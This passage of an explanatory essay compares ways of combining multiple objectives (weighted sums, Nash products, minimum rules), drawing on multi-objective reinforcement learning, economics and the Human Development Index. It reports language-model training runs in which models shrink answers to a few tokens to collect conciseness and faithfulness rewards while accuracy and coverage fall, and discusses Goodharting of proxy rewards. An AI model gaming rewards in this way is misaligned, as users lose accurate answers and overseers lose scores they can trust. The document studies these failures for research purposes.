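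Experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic. The linear method in *gTLO* (2022) and one of the baselines in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) converged to the two extreme solutions. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), linear weights led only to the two extremes.

The convex version in the last column changes only the treasure values. The first extra steps now gain 3.75 points each and the last ones only 0.65, so the frontier bulges outward. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that linear methods can in principle find all ten solutions in this version. In a test with treasure values from another paper, *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) found eight of the ten with linear weights and reports that a better choice of weights should find the rest. The number of policies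 a weighted sum can reach therefore depends on the frontier's shape, which a designer usually doesn't know in advance.

If only averages matter, the eight missing policies are no real loss. A submarine that tosses a coin between the nearest and the deepest treasure collects 62.5 points in 10 steps on average, which beats the 50-point treasure at 14 steps on both counts. Mixing policies this way turns the inward-curving frontier into a straight line. *SURF* (2026) uses a related idea, describing a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action, which makes the problem convex. But a submarine with fuel for only one voyage can't use the coin toss to get the 50-point treasure, because it comes back with either 1 point or 124. The weights also remain a poor control on a straight line, since they select one end or the other except at the tipping point. On other frontiers, according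 to *SURF*, many nearby weights can lead to nearly identical outcomes.

### Language models that trade accuracy for brevity

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested whether objectives also drop out when people train language models on several rewards. They compared nine scalarization algorithms. Five combine the rewards: linear weighting, weights that adapt during training, a Lagrangian method that turns objectives into constraints, PAMA, and smooth Tchebycheff scalarization (a softened minimum rule). The other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) combine the objectives' *gradients*, the directions in which each objective would change the model's parameters. They ran the experiments on nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using six datasets that covered mathematics, instruction following, programming, safety and summarization.

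The most detailed results come from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with three rewards of 0 or 1: accuracy for a correct final answer, clarity for visible steps and a marked answer, and conciseness for a response shorter than the average of all training responses so far. When the three rewards were added with equal weights, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, rose to about 0.5 early in training and then fell to 0.36. Clarity reached 0.99, and the average response shrank from 989 tokens (word fragments) to 113.

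Lu and Jiang trained the same model on accuracy alone to check whether accuracy might have fallen anyway, since reinforcement learning is often unstable. Accuracy ended at 0.535, which was 0.059 below its peak, compared with a drop of 0.141 under the linear sum of all three objectives. Most of the drop under the linear sum therefore came from the other two objectives.

Other tasks had similar losses. In programming, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shortened from 73 tokens to 19. In summarization, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank to about four tokens. Their faithfulness scores rose, because the faithfulness reward penalized words missing from the reference, and a four-token summary has few of those.

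Weighted sums are known to fail this way, but the non-linear and gradient-based methods did little better. On the two small Qwen2.5 models, all nine methods except PAMA lost at least 0.10 from their peak accuracy, and PAMA failed to learn the task on one model and hardly changed the other. MGDA, which searches for updates that harm no objective, lost as much as 0.42. On the instruction-following task, even the softened minimum rule collapsed to one-token responses and a helpfulness score of zero.

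The choice of model mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model of similar size, eight of ten methods (the nine and the paper's own) improved all three objectives together under the same training procedure. PAMA again failed to learn, and the linear sum was the only method that showed interference on accuracy, which fell by 0.20 from its peak. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base improved on every objective even under the linear sum, and its accuracy on algebra problems rose from 0.49 to 0.95. The linear sum combined the objectives in the same way for both models, so it can't explain the difference between them.

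The definition of conciseness is probably part of the problem. A model earns that reward by being shorter than its own past average, so it has to keep shortening its responses to keep earning it. When Lu and Jiang trained on conciseness alone, responses shrank to two tokens and accuracy fell to zero. A lower σ should make the optimizer stop earlier, but no choice of σ can fix a reward whose target length keeps falling.

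### The covariance law

The frontier determines where a perfect optimizer ends up. Lu and Jiang's theory concerns a single training step, and therefore depends on the responses the model produces now. In their idealized step, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(η·s), where s is its combined score and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Since e^(η·s) is close to 1 + η·s, a response whose score is above the average s̄ becomes more likely by a factor of about 1 + η·(s − s̄). Averaging an objective's reward r over the new probabilities gives

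change in the objective ≈ η · Cov(r, s)

The covariance is positive if responses with a high combined score also tend to do well on this objective, and negative if they tend to do badly. To a first approximation, the objective therefore rises if the covariance is positive and falls if it is negative. The law holds for any way of computing s, so combining objectives with a product or a minimum can also lower one of them.

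For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term per reward. With two rewards it is

Cov(r1, s) = w1·Var(r1) + w2·Cov(r1, r2)

The first term is never negative, and the second is negative if the two rewards are negatively correlated. Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of −0.05 with conciseness. With equal weights, accuracy's covariance with the score is 0.02 − 0.025 = −0.005, so training lowers accuracy. With weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on conciseness, it is 0.024 − 0.02 = 0.004, so training raises accuracy. If the model's responses hardly differ on an objective, that objective has little variance, and a more variable one can easily outweigh it.

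Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a model that has only two possible responses to a prompt. The "good" one does better on some objective, say accuracy, but the "bad" one has the higher combined score. Each step adds η·(s_bad − s_good) to the log-odds of the bad response. If each step adds 0.1 and the bad response starts at a probability of 1%, its probability reaches 50% after 46 steps and 99% after 92. Accuracy falls at every step toward the level of the bad response. The covariance between accuracy and score is −p(1 − p) times the gap in accuracy times the gap in score, where p is the probability of the bad response. It is always negative but close to zero when p is 1%, so someone monitoring it would see only a faint signal while there was still time to act.

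In the instruction-following experiment, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the score on 42% of prompts, by far the largest share of the three objectives, and it ended 0.04 below where it started. The main failures fit the law less well. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.50 to 0.36 although its covariance was negative on almost no prompts, and summarization coverage collapsed although its average covariance was positive. Lu and Jiang acknowledge these mismatches and attribute them to the law covering only one step at a time. They add a second analysis, in which training can stall near solutions that favor the easy objectives if the model gives little probability to the best response. This could explain why models differ, but some of its terms require too much computation for modern language models, so it remains a conjecture about these experiments.

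Conflicting gradients are another common explanation. Suppose one objective improves fastest in the direction (3, 0) and another in the direction (−1, 1). Moving along their sum, (2, 1), harms the second objective, though moving along (1, 2) would help both. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) address this weakness of weighted losses in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* with a method that corrects the update. But when Lu and Jiang measured the angles between gradients in their runs, they found mostly weak alignment and no persistent conflict, so conflicting gradients probably didn't cause the drop in accuracy there.

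The proposed correction, COVER, keeps the weighted sum but adjusts its weights. It raises an objective's weight while the covariance between that objective and the training signal is below a target. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, averaged over three runs, accuracy fell from its peak by 0.149 under linear weights and by 0.101 under COVER with the highest target. Final accuracy was higher under COVER (0.435 versus 0.358), but conciseness was lower (0.859 versus 0.959).

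The covariance never reached that target, so the controller raised the accuracy weight at every step until it made up 74% of the total. Targets of 0.15 and below, which are within accuracy's usual range of covariance, made no clear difference. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving accuracy more and more weight. Timing also seems to matter, since on the instruction-following task COVER followed constraints better (0.714) than a run with weights fixed at COVER's averages (0.676). COVER didn't prevent the collapse in summarization, where coverage lost nearly half its value within ten steps, before the controller had changed the weights much.

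### Rewards that disappear in the arithmetic

An objective can also lose its influence because of how a training algorithm processes the sum. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages each response. When there are several rewards, practitioners usually add them first and then normalize the total.

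*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of normalizing the summed rewards, using two responses and two rewards of 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other response earns both rewards, the advantages are the same, so the second reward makes no difference. The paper's alternative method, also called GDPO, normalizes each reward separately and adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case.

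Differences in scale have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Suppose that within a group the correctness reward has a standard deviation of 2, the format reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. Their sum then has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so getting the format right adds only about 0.5 to a response's advantage. Normalizing each reward separately increases that addition to 2.

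With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GDPO reached 32.8% average accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. A third variant subtracted the average but didn't divide by the standard deviation. It reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format, even though GDPO's improvement on both objectives shows that they were compatible.

However, separate normalization doesn't make objectives equally easy. In a second experiment, the model had to solve mathematics problems correctly and stay under 4,000 tokens. Under both algorithms, it learned to stay within the limit in roughly the first 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) describe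 a hypothetical user with the same problem. The user cares three times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness and sets the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, but still gets a model that doesn't behave as intended.

Changing the score worked better than changing the weights. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, GDPO with the ordinary length reward had lowered the model's accuracy from 55.4% to 53.1%. With the conditional reward, accuracy rose to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. If c is 1 for a correct answer and l is 1 for a short one, the new score is c + c·l, or c·(1 + l). No CES function can make correctness essential while treating brevity as a bonus, as this score does.

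### Harsanyi's defence of the sum

Despite these failures, a well-known theorem supports adding objectives up. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi considered a society choosing among gambles. He assumed that the preferences of each person and of society obey the axioms of expected utility, so that each values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that society's score is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. The weights are positive if society also prefers whatever benefits someone and harms no one.

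To see the core of the proof, suppose option X gives two people utilities of (100, 0), Y gives them (0, 100) and Z gives them (50, 50). Both people are indifferent between Z and a coin toss between X and Y, so society must be too. Society values the coin toss at the average of its scores for X and Y, so Z must have that average score. A score that behaves this way for every possible mixture is linear. The product of utilities doesn't behave this way because it is 0 for X and Y but 2,500 for Z.

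But the theorem adds utilities, and a utility can be a curved function of the goods behind it. If the components are goods for two people, and each person's utility is the square root of what they receive, the sum of utilities ranks outcomes the same way as a CES score with σ = 2. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports an additive score, but as the first section explained, an additive score can have any σ above zero. A designer who adds up raw reward levels also assumes that each utility is linear in them, which the theorem does not justify.

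The assumption about indifference is harder to defend when the components are qualities of one object instead of the welfare of different people. Suppose one model gives correct but long answers half the time and wrong but short ones the other half, while a second gives correct short answers half the time and wrong long ones the other half. Each is correct half the time and short half the time, so any weighted sum of the two rewards ranks them equally. Most users would prefer the second, because a short wrong answer isn't worth much. Decision theorists call indifference in such cases *additive independence*. The conditional reward of Liu and colleagues, c·(1 + l), where c is 1 for a correct answer and l is 1 for a short one (and each is 0 otherwise), averages 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second.

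Even for people, some economists reject the assumption that society should obey the expected-utility axioms. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that if two people have an equal claim to something indivisible, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. But under Harsanyi's assumptions, a society that is indifferent about which of them gets it must also be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing one of them outright.

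### Armstrong's defence of going to the extreme

The AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong defended the corner solution in a 2019 post, *When Goodharting is optimal*. "Goodharting" means pushing a measure so hard that it stops tracking what it was supposed to measure. In his example, a robot can move one square left or right each turn along a row of three squares. It assigns a 50.1% probability to the true reward being 1 for each turn on the left square, and 49.9% to it being 1 for each turn on the right square. The robot maximizes its expected reward by going left and staying there forever.

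Armstrong argues that giving up the right square entirely over a difference of 0.2 percentage points is not a mistake, even from the standpoint of someone who wants the robot on the right. Suppose that person doesn't yet know which hypothesis will turn out to be more probable, and each has an equal chance. A robot that commits to one side then gives them an even chance of a full reward, or half a reward per turn on average. A robot that divides its time equally gives them slightly less than half, because every crossing wastes a turn in the middle, so they would object to the commitment only after learning that the right was the less probable side.

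Armstrong argues that people still fear such outcomes because they don't believe value is linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun doesn't seem as good as one with both. He then modifies the robot's rewards so that after n turns on a square, another turn there is worth only 1/(log n + 1). With any discounting of the future and any positive probabilities, the best policy now returns to both squares infinitely often.

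He lists four conditions under which people needn't be unduly afraid of Goodharting:

- The optimizer weighs all candidate reward functions by their probability, instead of maximizing only the most likely one.
- The ideal reward function is among the candidates, and its probability isn't unfairly low (a preference for simple functions could make it so).
- The candidates are normalized to comparable scales.
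- If the ideal reward has diminishing returns, the learning process takes this into account explicitly.

If some of these fail, he expects less harm when the frontier is rounded and there are gains from trade. For example, if the robot could also reach a square worth 0.7 under the left hypothesis and 0.5 under the right one, it would stay there, because the expected reward there is 0.60 rather than 0.501.

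The argument is sound if value is linear, and it correctly attributes the problem to the gap between a linear proxy and a curved true value. People's fear is less clear as evidence of what they believe. Armstrong attributes only part of it to diminishing returns, and the second condition suggests another source, the suspicion that the score leaves out something important. Someone who thought value was linear could still fear a strong optimizer for that reason.

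The third condition, normalization, also does less than Armstrong hoped. He expected it to stop optimizers from favoring whichever reward is easiest to raise. In the mathematics experiment of Liu and colleagues, both rewards ran from 0 to 1 and GDPO normalized each separately, but the model still optimized the easier reward first.

Even if the robot returns to both squares infinitely often, it can still neglect one of them for a very long time. If it gave the left hypothesis a probability of 99%, it would stay on the left for more than 10^42 turns before a first turn on the right had a higher expected value than another turn on the left.

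A commenter on the post added that an optimizer unsure how fast returns diminish may act as if they hardly diminish at all. In the budget example, suppose the designer thinks it equally likely that value is x1 + x2 or ln x1 + ln x2. An optimizer that maximizes the average of the two chooses about (98, 1), close to the corner, because the linear score varies over a much larger range than the logarithmic one. Armstrong replied by suggesting renormalization. Dividing the linear score by its maximum of 100 moves the choice to about (56, 22), so how much of component 2 the optimizer keeps depends almost entirely on how the designer scales two equally probable hypotheses.

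## Products: shares that hold and zeros that annihilate

Scaling matters so much in Armstrong's example because the optimizer adds the two hypotheses' scores. If it multiplied them, dividing one hypothesis's scores by 100 would divide every option's product by 100 and leave the ranking unchanged.

Under the product rule, the logarithm of the score is w1·ln x1 + w2·ln x2. It rises at a rate of w1/x1 as component 1 grows, so the pull on a component is its weight divided by its level. With equal weights, the pull on a component at level 5 is ten times the pull on one at level 50. Under a weighted sum, the pull on a component equals its weight at every level.

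An optimizer with a budget compares each component's pull per unit of cost. For component 1 this is w1/(c1·x1), the weight divided by the amount spent on that component. The optimizer shifts budget toward the component with the higher ratio until the two ratios are equal, so spending shares equal the weights at σ = 1. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a budget of 100, it spends 70 on component 1 and 30 on component 2, whatever the unit costs.

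The guarantee applies to how much the optimizer spends on each component, not to how many units it gets. If component 2's unit cost rises from 2 to 20, the optimizer still spends 30 on it but gets 1.5 units instead of 15.

Units don't change the ranking under a product either. Measuring clinics in hundreds divides every option's x2 by 100, which multiplies every score by the same constant. Under a sum, it has the same effect as cutting the weight on clinics to a hundredth. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with programs that gather gold, gems and swords on a grid. A program trained on a weighted sum tended to neglect swords when every item was worth the same, but gathered swords and ignored gems when they raised a sword's value to 50. A program trained on the geometric mean of the three totals kept roughly the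 same balanced mix in both cases.

### Where zero lies

A designer who uses a product still has to decide what counts as zero. Suppose the city already has 10 clinics that it got for free. If the score counts only new clinics, the optimizer picks (50, 25) as before. If the score also counts the existing clinics, it becomes x1·(x2 + 10), and the optimizer builds only 20 new ones.

| Score | Component 1 | Component 2 |
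|---|---|---|
| x1·(x2 − 20) | 30 | 35 |
| x1·x2 | 50 | 25 |
| x1·(x2 + 10) | 60 | 20 |
| x1·(x2 + 50) | 100 | 0 |

In the last row, the optimizer sacrifices component 2 as completely under the product as it would under a sum. In the first row, component 2 is worthless below 20 units, so the optimizer secures those 20 and then splits the remaining 60 of the budget evenly. A designer who knows the level at which a component stops working can therefore protect it by setting its score to zero at that level.

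When levels are negative, the plain product can rank a worse outcome above a better one. Two levels of −10 give 100, while two levels of 5 give only 25. Fan and colleagues avoid this by considering only policies with non-negative totals. They also maximize the sum of ln(x + λ) instead of ln x, where λ is a small positive number, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This moves the zero point down by λ, so the marginal gain from raising a component at zero is w/λ instead of infinite. A large λ would let the optimizer abandon components again.

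An exact zero causes a different problem when the optimizer can't remove it. If no available option raises component 2 above zero, every option scores zero, so the score gives the optimizer no reason to improve anything else.

### Nash's bargaining solution

In his 1950 paper *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash derived the product from a few requirements. Two people have to agree on one option, or on a gamble among several. If they can't agree, both get a known fallback, called the *disagreement point*. Nash wanted a rule for choosing the option that meets four conditions:

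- It never picks an option if another would be better for one person and no worse for the other.
- If the two people's positions are interchangeable, it gives them equal utility.
- Rescaling or shifting either person's utility doesn't change the choice.
- Removing options that the rule didn't choose doesn't change the choice.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It maximizes the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point.

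The proof starts by setting both utilities to 0 at the disagreement point and scaling them so that the option with the highest product is (1, 1). No feasible option can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, a gamble that gave it a small chance and otherwise gave (1, 1) would have a product above 1. If every option with a sum of at most 2 were available, the two people's positions would be interchangeable, and the first two conditions would require (1, 1). Removing the unavailable options doesn't change the choice, and neither does undoing the scaling.

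At this scaling, (1, 1) also has the highest sum and the highest minimum. Maximizing the product therefore selects an option that also maximizes both the sum and the minimum of correctly scaled utilities. But the correct scales depend on which options are feasible, so a designer can't fix them in advance and then maximize the sum.

The product rule needs a zero point, which in Nash's setting is what each party gets if negotiation fails. Roads and clinics have no such fallback, so a designer who multiplies objectives like these has to choose a zero without help from the theory. The argument for multiplying is stronger when the components are people's interests. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compared how the Nash product and the utilitarian sum would divide resources among groups with different preferences, and found that people strongly preferred the Nash product's recommendations.

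### An agent torn between two goals

Scott Garrabrant, an AI-alignment researcher, applied Nash's rule to conflicts inside a single agent. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, uses that name for a group of methods that tend to maximize a geometric mean. In one example, an agent puts two-thirds of its weight on saving the world and one-third on playing video games. It could be in any of five worlds, and the same effort is twice as likely to save world 2 as world 1, three times as likely to save world 3, and so on. The agent decides in advance what share p of its time to spend on saving each world. The two utilities are

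saving = p1 + 2·p2 + 3·p3 + 4·p4 + 5·p5

games = 5 − (p1 + p2 + p3 + p4 + p5)

where the first should really have an astronomically large number in front. With that number included, a weighted sum never lets the agent play. If both utilities run from 0 to 1 instead, the weighted sum lets it play all the time in world 1 and never in the others.

The product rule maximizes saving^(2/3) · games^(1/3), so the astronomical number makes no difference. The agent spends all its time on games in worlds 1 and 2 and all its time working in worlds 3, 4 and 5, so games get 40% of its time overall.

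Garrabrant considers this unfair to the wish to play, because that wish is local. Someone in world 5 who wants to play a game gains nothing from games in world 1. Garrabrant therefore treats the wish to play in each world as a separate party with a weight of 1/15. The wish to save the world remains one party, since it matters equally in every world.

| World | Time spent on saving, with one party for games | With five parties for games |
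|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% |

Even under the revised rule, the agent spends no time saving world 1. Little is lost, because effort there does a fifth as much good as in world 5, and the world-saving party can make up the loss in other worlds. If the parties had bargained over each world separately, the agent would have spent two-thirds of its time on saving in every world. The utility from saving would still have been 10, but games would have received only 1.67 units of time instead of 2.28.

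A product protects only the quantities it multiplies. The utility from saving is itself a sum over worlds, so the optimizer can drop one of its terms completely. If a designer adds three safety measures and multiplies the total by helpfulness, the optimizer can still drop two of the measures.

### Gambles and the independence axiom

The main objection to geometric rationality concerns gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if it maximized the average of some utility function. The axioms are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and *On The Independence Axiom* describes the first three as relatively uncontroversial. Independence requires that if an agent prefers B to A, it also prefers a gamble with an 80% chance of C and a 20% chance of B to the same gamble with A in place of B.

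Garrabrant gives up independence. In his example, a married couple has to choose a city. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like best. Suppose the utilities for Alice and Bob are (6, 2) in Atlanta, (2, 7) in Boston and (2, 10) in California. With only Atlanta and Boston available, the products are 12 and 14, so the couple chooses Boston.

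Now suppose they have an 80% chance of moving to California and have to plan for the other 20%. With Atlanta as the backup, their expected utilities are 2.8 and 8.4, whose product is 23.5. With Boston, they are 2 and 9.4, whose product is 18.8. They choose Atlanta, because Bob already does well from the chance of California. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their preference.

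Critics argue that someone could exploit people with such preferences. When the job falls through, a stranger could offer to switch the couple to Boston for a small fee. If they compared the two cities afresh, they would pay, and they would have been better off planning on Boston from the start.

Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse. They chose a plan that was fair across all the possibilities, and they stick to it even after learning that California is no longer possible. This prevents the exploitation, but it requires them to give weight to a possibility they know didn't happen.

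Readers of Garrabrant's posts also objected that both spouses could do better if they moved to Boston and Bob compensated Alice. Garrabrant replied that he was assuming efficient compensation was impossible. Another objection was that a standard utility function can represent the couple's choices if it treats "Atlanta after losing the job" and "Atlanta with no job in prospect" as different outcomes. This keeps their choices consistent with the axioms, but the couple would still need a rule for how much the lost chance should count, and the product of expected utilities is one such rule.

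Some uses of a geometric mean satisfy independence. The couple violates it because they average each person's utility over the possibilities before multiplying. An optimizer that multiplies the levels within each outcome and then averages the products satisfies all four axioms, since the product is an ordinary utility function. *Kelly betting*, in which a gambler maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, also satisfies them.

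The zero point matters for gambles too. *The Geometric Expectation*, one of Garrabrant's posts, defines his average as the product of the possible values, each raised to the power of its probability. A commenter considered a coin flip that pays $100 or one cent. The formula values the flip at $1 when applied to the payoff alone. For someone who starts with $1,000, applying it to total wealth gives $1,048.81, so the flip is worth $48.81, close to its average payoff of about $50.

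### Averaging before or after multiplying

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the two orders *scalarized expected returns* (average first, then combine) and *expected scalarized returns* (combine first, then average). The program that ended at (100, 0) or (0, 100) scored 50 under the first and 0 under the second. Fan and colleagues use a similar coin flip to show that the order can change which policy scores higher. The flip gives one of two users a return of 1 and the other 0, while the alternative always gives each user slightly less than half, say 0.49. The coin flip scores higher than the alternative if the optimizer averages first, but lower if it multiplies first.

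Both users expect 0.5 from the coin flip rather than 0.49, so an optimizer that multiplies first rejects an option they both prefer in advance. An optimizer that averages first accepts the coin flip but violates independence, as the married couple does. No product rule can avoid both problems, because Harsanyi's theorem shows that only a weighted sum satisfies its conditions.

Averaging before multiplying suits a policy that runs many times, like the traffic light mentioned earlier, while multiplying before averaging suits one that runs only once. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) adds that combining the rewards at each step suits problems like car collisions, since many light bumps don't add up to the injury from one violent crash.

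The same problem can involve harm on several timescales. Mertens and colleagues describe three workers who share three toxic tasks, with harm rising steeply at a dose of about 25 in a day or 400 in a month. The most skilled worker receives an average of 17.5 a day on the worst task, which is below the daily threshold but adds up to 525 over 30 days. The next most skilled would receive 28 a day, so sharing the task protects the first worker over the month but puts the second over the daily threshold. A score based only on daily doses or only on monthly doses leaves out one of these harms.

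### The Human Development Index

The best-known switch from a sum to a product took place in 2010. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index, or HDI, which combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income per person. It first converts each into an index that runs from 0 to 1. For income it uses the logarithm, because, according to UNDP's *Technical Notes*, each additional dollar does less to expand what people are able to do. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the two formulas:

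old HDI = (health + schooling + income) / 3

new HDI = (health · schooling · income)^(1/3)

*What the New HDI Tells Us About Africa*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, defends the change and explains that the old formula made the three components perfect substitutes. How much better health raised a country's score didn't depend on how healthy the country already was, even if it had just been through an HIV epidemic. Under the geometric mean, improving a component raises the score more when a country has less of it.

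Zimbabwe shows how much the choice of mean can matter. By the 2010 report's figures, Zimbabwe's indices were about 0.43 for health, 0.52 for schooling and 0.012 for income. Their arithmetic mean is 0.32, but their geometric mean is 0.14. The income index was so low because UNDP set its zero at $163 a year, the lowest income on record, and Zimbabwe's income was $176.

The economist Martin Ravallion asked what this implied about the value of life. Let L be life expectancy, Y income and Y0 the income that counts as zero. Life expectancy counts from 20 years, so one more year raises the health index by a fraction 1/(L − 20). One more dollar raises the income index by a fraction 1/(Y·ln(Y/Y0)). Equal fractional changes offset each other in a product, so a year of life is worth

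Y·ln(Y/Y0) / (L − 20) dollars of annual income

For Zimbabwe, where life expectancy was 47, this gives about 50 cents. Ravallion's figure, in VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, is $0.51. A policy that raised average income by 52 cents a year and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised Zimbabwe's HDI. His figure for Qatar, in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), is $8,800.

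Under the arithmetic mean, a year of life is worth about a tenth of annual income in every country, which comes to $18 in Zimbabwe. Switching to the geometric mean multiplies this value by the ratio of the income index to the health index. That ratio is usually below 1, which explains why Ravallion found that the switch lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), he also objected that the new index sets the value of extra schooling at many times its economic returns.

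NYU's institute argued in defence that critics should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like its conclusions. Ravallion answered that the degree of substitution in an index is entirely a matter of its trade-offs, so nobody can care about one and ignore the other. He is right, since the marginal rate of substitution is itself a trade-off. A later reply, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, grants that Ravallion's preferred indices have more sensible trade-offs but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. It traces both faults to particular axioms and shows how to build an index without them.

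Much of the damage came from the zero point. The top of each scale cancels out of the formula for the value of a year, since changing it only changes the units, but Y0 remains. *Human development index*, an encyclopedia article, gives $100 as the income that counts as zero. With that figure, a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been worth about $3.70, seven times as much. This is still far below $18, because a product rises fastest with whichever factor is closest to zero, and in Zimbabwe that was income. The index can therefore put income ahead of health after an epidemic if the country is also very poor, which is the opposite of what UNDP's defenders wanted.

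### Training on Nash welfare

For a program that learns by trial and error, the order of averaging also affects how hard the problem is. Fan and colleagues note that an efficient method can find the policy with the highest geometric mean of expected returns. But they prove that unless P = NP, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected geometric mean in every case, even when the program knows exactly what each action will do. The same difficulty arises in dividing indivisible goods, where giving one person a house affects who should get the car.

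The program also needs a memory. Suppose one of ten users, chosen at random, receives a point, and the program must then give a point to all but one of the ten. If it remembers who received the first point, it can leave out that user, and everyone ends up with one point. A program without memory leaves out the right user only a tenth of the time. In the other cases someone ends up with no points and the score is 0, so its average score is 0.1 instead of 1.

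Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a running total of each user's rewards and estimates what each user would receive after every possible action. It then chooses the action that gives the highest geometric mean, across users, of past plus expected future rewards. The estimates converge, but the resulting policy isn't necessarily optimal.

Welfare Q-Learning was tested on a simulated taxi that carries one passenger at a time and earns a separate reward for each route. The weighted sum favored the shortest route. It achieved the highest total reward but the lowest geometric mean, and none of the weights tried produced rewards on every route. Welfare Q-Learning had the highest geometric mean and the second-highest total, so balancing the routes meant fewer deliveries. It also learned more slowly as the number of routes grew.

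Later work extends the approach to *bandits*, problems in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) gives three reasons for using Nash welfare: it favors any improvement that harms no one, it penalizes inequality more gently than the minimum rule, and multiplying all utilities by the same constant doesn't change the best choice. Sums and all other CES scores share the last property, but only the product keeps the same best choice when each utility is multiplied by a different constant. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) multiplies the expected utilities of several agents, but each agent's utility is a weighted sum of objectives, so the product protects every agent but not every objective.

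Researchers have also trained language models on products of objectives. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with GRPO to teach a model to edit drug molecules. The model had to improve a molecule's weak properties by a set margin and keep its good ones within the same margin. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that others had already fine-tuned for the task.

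| Reward | Successful edits | Similarity to original molecule | Relative improvement in weak properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 0.58 | 51.4 |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 0.35 | 21.5 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 | 108.4 |
| Geometric mean of reshaped scores | 48.9% | 0.59 | 96.1 |

Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse on all three measures than no reinforcement learning. The geometric mean raised the success rate and the relative improvement, and left similarity unchanged. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the sum favoring easy properties at the expense of others. But the properties also had very different scales, with required margins between 0.1 and 1.0. A property's scale changes its weight in a sum but not in a product, and the ablation didn't include an arithmetic mean of the reshaped scores. Some of the product's advantage may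 therefore come from being unaffected by units, which a designer could also achieve by rescaling the terms of a sum.

The reshaping in the last row passes each property through an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at the target for a weak property and flattens out above it, so it can't have helped merely by changing units. The model then gains little from pushing a property far past its target, which fits the lower average improvement in that row. The curve also never reaches zero, so one failed property can't make the whole reward zero. On combinations of properties the model hadn't trained on, the full method raised the success rate from 24.4% to 39.5%, but relative improvement fell from 27.3 to 19.5.

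Nash-MTL, one of the methods that Lu and Jiang tested, chooses each training update to maximize the product of the objectives' immediate improvements, with the current model as the disagreement point. Each objective's weight in the update is then one divided by its improvement, whereas a product of the objectives' levels would give it a weight of one divided by its level. An objective that has already fallen close to zero therefore gets no extra weight for being low. This may help explain why Nash-MTL, like most of the other methods, failed to preserve accuracy on the small Qwen2.5 models.

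## The minimum rule and the veto problem

Even under a product, an optimizer can sacrifice one objective for another, since halving one component leaves the score unchanged if another of equal weight doubles. Under the minimum rule, a gain in one component can't make up for a low level in another. A minimum of 30 means every component is at 30 or above, while a geometric mean of 30 is compatible with levels of 900 and 1. But the minimum rule also gives each component a *veto*, because one low component can stop gains in all the others from raising the score.

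The guarantee covers each component only up to the level of the worst one. If two components are at 30 and 80, the optimizer can reduce the second by 50 units without lowering the score.

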